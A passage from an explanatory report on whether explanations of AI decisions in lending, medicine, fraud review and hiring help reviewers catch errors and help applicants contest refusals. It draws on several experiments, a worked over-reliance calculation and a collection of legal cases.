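A customer who compares labels should send each version of the input several times, because the output can vary by chance. Chaughule and colleagues ran identical inputs twice through another published system, running on a small Llama model, and its suspicion grade changed for 21 of 40 addresses. The customer should also repeat the tests whenever the supplier updates the model. SR 26-2, which excludes generative AI, gives US banks no procedure for this.

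### A refusal letter

Suppose a US lender lets a language model decide on loan applications that include a short letter from the applicant. The model refuses one and writes that the applicant's debts are too high for their income. The lender runs the same application 20 more times and gets 18 refusals. Halving the debts reduces the refusals to 17, while rewriting the letter in formal English and changing nothing else reduces them to four.

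The style of the letter affected this decision far more than the debts did, though the debts may well be high and a loan officer would find them a convincing reason. A notice that cited only the debts would leave out a principal reason, contrary to the US rule that a lender must state the factors it actually used.

If the lender reported the writing style instead, the notice would be accurate, and the lender would have to explain to its own managers why style affects who gets a loan. If the tests had indicated that religion or sex affected the decision, no notice could have made it legal, because US law bans lenders from discriminating on those grounds.

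The 60 test runs cover only two factors in one application. A lender that sends thousands of refusals could not test every factor in every case this way, so letting a scorecard decide and taking the reasons from its points would be safer.

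## Do explanations help people catch errors and contest decisions?

An accurate explanation prevents a mistake only if a reviewer notices that the model is wrong and overrules it, or a rejected applicant notices and gets the firm to reconsider. In most experiments, explanations did little to help reviewers catch mistakes, though they helped in some trials with loan officers. Researchers know more about what applicants understand from explanations than about whether explanations help them win a challenge.

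### A biased model in the hospital

The best-known trial comes from medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

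Without the model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the predictions changed that, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect. Even at the top of that range, they would have recovered less than two thirds of the loss.

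The clinicians had other evidence and were free to disagree, so a lack of information or authority can't explain the result. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased model's heatmaps highlighted features such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. But a doctor can't tell from a bright patch over a bone that the model is using bone density to guess the patient's age.

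### Trust in right and wrong answers

Following a model's wrong advice is called over-reliance. An explanation can increase over-reliance, because a reason makes a recommendation more convincing whether or not the recommendation is right.

Suppose a bank's model gives the right yes-or-no recommendation in 900 of 1,000 cases, and its reviewers follow 80% of the recommendations, whether or not they are right. The reviewers follow 720 correct recommendations and reject 20 wrong ones, so they decide 740 cases correctly. The bank then adds explanations, and the reviewers follow 90% of the recommendations. They now follow 810 correct ones and reject 10 wrong ones, so they decide 820 cases correctly. Their accuracy has risen from 74% to 82%, but they catch only 10 of the model's 100 mistakes instead of 20. The bank would decide more cases correctly, 900, if it dropped the reviewers and followed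 every recommendation.

A trial can miss over-reliance if it reports only overall accuracy or shows people only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the advice was correct in all its cases, which it lists as a limitation.

Reviewers can over-rely on a model even when it gives no explanation. In a study of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that participants followed a discriminatory AI's advice on hiring and lending as readily as a fair one's.

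### Apartments with too many bathrooms

An interpretable model doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people also saw the model's formula, which had either two or eight features.

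People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. The model priced two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms far too high, and people who could see a formula corrected these prices less than people who couldn't.

The later experiments suggest that the formula gave people too much to look at. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. A note pointing out an apartment's unusual layout almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula. A lender could use both remedies, but it can only flag cases it can recognise as unusual.

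The participants were members of the public who each judged a dozen apartments. The results are relevant to an employee who has a minute for each case, but much less so to a validator who has a week to study the coefficients.

### Fraud analysts

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tested explanations on fraud analysts doing their usual job. A large online retailer automatically accepts payments that its fraud model scores as low-risk and rejects those with very high scores. Analysts review most of the payments in between. Three of these analysts assessed 500 real past transactions with each of seven versions of their review screen. They could accept a payment, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague.

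The main measure was revenue lost compared with perfect decisions, because accepting a fraudulent payment costs the retailer more than blocking a good one. Time per decision included a penalty for cases passed to a senior colleague.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details | 9.5% | 79.2 | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 49.3% |
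| The same, with SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 38.4% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 40.5% |
| The same, with LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 38.7% |
| The same, with random features as reasons | 9.0% | 56.3 | 38.7% |
| The same, with irrelevant features as reasons | 9.7% | 62.2 | 29.9% |

The score alone made the analysts much faster. The three real explanation methods slowed them down again without significantly changing the revenue lost or the fraud caught, and random features did about as well as the real explanations. The analysts felt sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. They rated the random and irrelevant explanations low, so they could tell something was wrong with those explanations, but noticing it did not improve their decisions.

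The study had only three analysts, and they always saw the explanations after the other versions, so practice may have affected the results. Still, the study is more realistic than *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), an earlier study with the same analysts in which explanations improved accuracy. In the earlier study, half the transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the retailer's actual review queue, and the analysts could not pass a case on.

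*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar pattern in a small trial. When 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans saw an AI's prediction, their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7%. When they also saw a heatmap, their accuracy was 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

### Loan decisions

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 members of the public to accept or reject eight loan applications each. Some participants had no AI, some saw only the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation. Feature-based explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by an estimated 40% and counterfactual ones by 48%, but neither result met the study's strict threshold for significance.

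A follow-up analysis suggests that the counterfactuals helped mainly when the AI was wrong, which is when reviewers most need help. But participants found them harder to understand than feature-based explanations, so a bank that chose between the two based on staff preference might pick the less useful one.

Field experiments with professional loan evaluators are more encouraging. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu describes an experiment that varied whether evaluators could see the main reasons behind an algorithm's recommendation. Seeing the reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it helped them choose the right cases to overrule. They tended to overrule it when its reasons seemed to contradict each other, and they rejected fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed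 too often made worse decisions. Lu gives no effect sizes in the interview, so a bank can't tell whether the gain would pay for the extra work.

*1 + 1 > 2?* reports a two-stage experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators given explanations but not extensive information about the borrower could not improve on the machine's decisions. Those given both significantly reduced defaults compared with the machine alone, and the gap between men and women shrank. The explanation seems to have prompted them to connect the features it listed with other facts that the machine had not accounted for. For example, if the stated reason was irregular income, an evaluator might find in the file a seasonal contract that the employer renews every year.

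This may be why explanations helped here but not in the fraud study. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that their model used the same signals as the analysts. If so, its explanations could only repeat what the analysts already knew.

Two other lending studies support the value of independent information, although they did not test explanations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that loan officers at a small-business lender added more to profits when they used soft information (knowledge that is hard to record in a database, such as an impression of the owner), and less when they were mentally tired. *Second Opinions* used the online lender LendingClub's random selection of some borrowers for verification by a person. The interest rates that followed this review helped predict defaults beyond the AI's own predictions.

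Reviewers also need permission to disagree with a tool, but they can use that permission badly. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites a study of 15 service firms in which managers who overruled a hiring test's recommendations more often tended to make worse hires. The review warns that a tool's interface can make unsupported reasons look authoritative. It proposes comparing recruiters who work alone, recruiters who see only a score, and recruiters who see a score with reasons linked to evidence in the CV. An employer that introduces a screening tool could run this comparison before relying on recruiters to check the tool.

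### Reviewers who would rather not know

Reviewers may also avoid an explanation that would be useful to them. In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's default predictions to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it, even though its recommendation would have made the most money.

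But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when Chan described them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics, which suggests that participants did not want to learn about the discrimination. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when the explanations would have made their decisions more accurate.

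*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes another experiment, in which people made parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus information about how biased the AI was. It reports that this information made their decisions fairer. The participants were not experts, and they could hardly avoid the information, whereas participants in Chan's experiment could avoid the explanation. A firm that wants its reviewers to notice bias should therefore not put the explanation behind an optional button or pay reviewers only for repaid loans.

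### What applicants take from an explanation

The people affected have a different problem. They often read more into an explanation than it contains. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about an applicant who wanted a higher credit card limit. When a chart showed that a feature had lowered the score, four took this as evidence of which way the feature should change, but a feature attribution doesn't show what would happen if the value rose. Seven assumed that the features listed in a counterfactual had mattered most to the original decision, although they were only part of the smallest change that would reverse it.

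Giving people more explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes. Some people used a second chart to confirm what they had wrongly inferred from the first.

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online with ten questions about two applicants. The explanation answered only four of the questions, and the right response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". One group saw only explanations. A second group practised with a chatbot that told them when the explanation could not answer a question. A third group's chatbot also gave them a different explanation that answered it. Nobody could use the chatbot during the test.

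| Type of explanation | Explanation only | Chatbot states the limits | Chatbot also supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Curve showing how the score changes with a feature | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

Most of the improvement came from questions whose answers were not in the explanation. Among people shown feature attributions, those without a chatbot got about 37% of these questions right, and those with the full chatbot got about 73%. The chatbot groups spent around six minutes longer on the study, so extra time and practice may explain part of the gain, but not the difference between the two chatbot groups, which took about equally long.

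This is good evidence that guidance improves understanding, but an applicant who understands an explanation may still overlook an error in their data. In the FCA's experiment, an overview of the available data made people worse at spotting wrong data. Both studies used hypothetical decisions, whereas a real applicant would have the advantage of knowing whether they had missed a payment.

### From understanding to a successful challenge

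*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that an applicant who accepts a refusal needs different things from one who contests it. The first wants to know what to change, while the second believes the decision was wrong from the start. Suppose a lender says that £5,000 more income would have secured the loan. This gives the first applicant a target, but it gives the second no evidence that they would have repaid on their present income. If the lender's model would have approved the same person with a lower income, that would suggest an error somewhere, but it would not prove that this refusal was wrong.

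Information other than an explanation can also help people contest a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives the example of telling people how uncertain the model was about their case. An applicant who learned that the model had been nearly undecided would have a better argument for a review, provided that someone was required to consider the argument.

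Legal cases offer some evidence on what helps people win. *Beyond Explanation* collected 168 cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 and recorded how good an explanation people had received and whether they had access to evidence, such as the system's outputs or comparable cases. It counted a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000 as a success. The table covers the resolved cases with enough information to rate the explanation.

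| Quality of the explanation | Successes with access to evidence | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific factors with weights or thresholds | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| General factors | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

People with evidence nearly always succeeded, whether the explanation was good or bad. But lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, and people lacked access to evidence in only 13 of these cases. One researcher coded all the cases and counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so strong cases were more likely to count as having access. The figures do not show that more people would win if they were given evidence, and they can't rule out that an explanation first alerted some people to a problem.

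We also can't tell from these cases how many refused applicants ask for reasons or appeal, because the collection covers only people who had already made a formal challenge. None of the experiments above followed real applicants from refusal to appeal. Without these figures, nobody can say how many mistakes a better letter would correct.

A calculation illustrates why the later steps matter. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 people because of errors in their data, and 60 of them read the reasons. If half of those readers recognise the error and a third of those 30 appeal, the lender receives ten appeals. If it corrects half the errors reported, five people get their loans. A letter clear enough for all 60 readers to recognise the error would raise this to ten. Correcting every reported error would have the same effect, even with the original letter. A lender could count its requests, appeals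 and reversals, and check a random sample of refusals to estimate how many errors go unreported.

### Auditors, journalists and courts

One reply is that people other than the applicant can use the explanation. Firms also have to explain themselves to people with more time, expertise and power than the applicant, and may take more care as a result.

Some cases support the view that explanations help people catch errors and contest decisions. In the Dun & Bradstreet litigation, the Vienna court noticed that the information CK had received about her good credit standing contradicted the refusal. Lu's loan evaluators also caught mistakes by looking for contradictions. In the Earnest case, the Massachusetts attorney general could enforce the duty to give accurate reasons. *Beyond Explanation* found that government agencies and well-resourced public interest groups had access to evidence in all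 85 of their resolved cases.

But outsiders often find faults in a system without reading its explanations. They can test it, as the journalists in Munich did, or study its results. *Beyond Explanation* describes a US case against iTutorGroup, whose hiring software filtered out older applicants. The federal employment regulator found the pattern by comparing outcomes across applicants, and the company settled for $365,000.

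Tests of individual decisions can also help an auditor choose which ones to examine. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranks decisions by how strongly bias appears to have affected each one. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the candidates whom bias had harmed, while reviewing a random 5% found 6%. Somebody would still have to persuade the employer to reconsider those candidates.

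The evidence that having to give reasons makes firms more careful is weaker. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest sent inaccurate reasons even though federal law required accurate ones, and Earnest settled only after a regulator investigated. Chan's participants avoided explanations when learning the reasons might have cost them money, and a firm may have the same motive. A duty to give reasons is therefore more likely to improve a model if someone outside the firm checks them.

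*Beyond Explanation* proposes giving applicants a tool like the auditor's. A person rejected by an algorithm could submit up to 50 altered versions of their application to a copy of the system and see how the result changed. In the paper's invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42, below the cut-off of 0.60. Changing only her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. She would have grounds for an appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference. The firm might make the test copy behave better than the live system, so regulators would also have to run unannounced tests.
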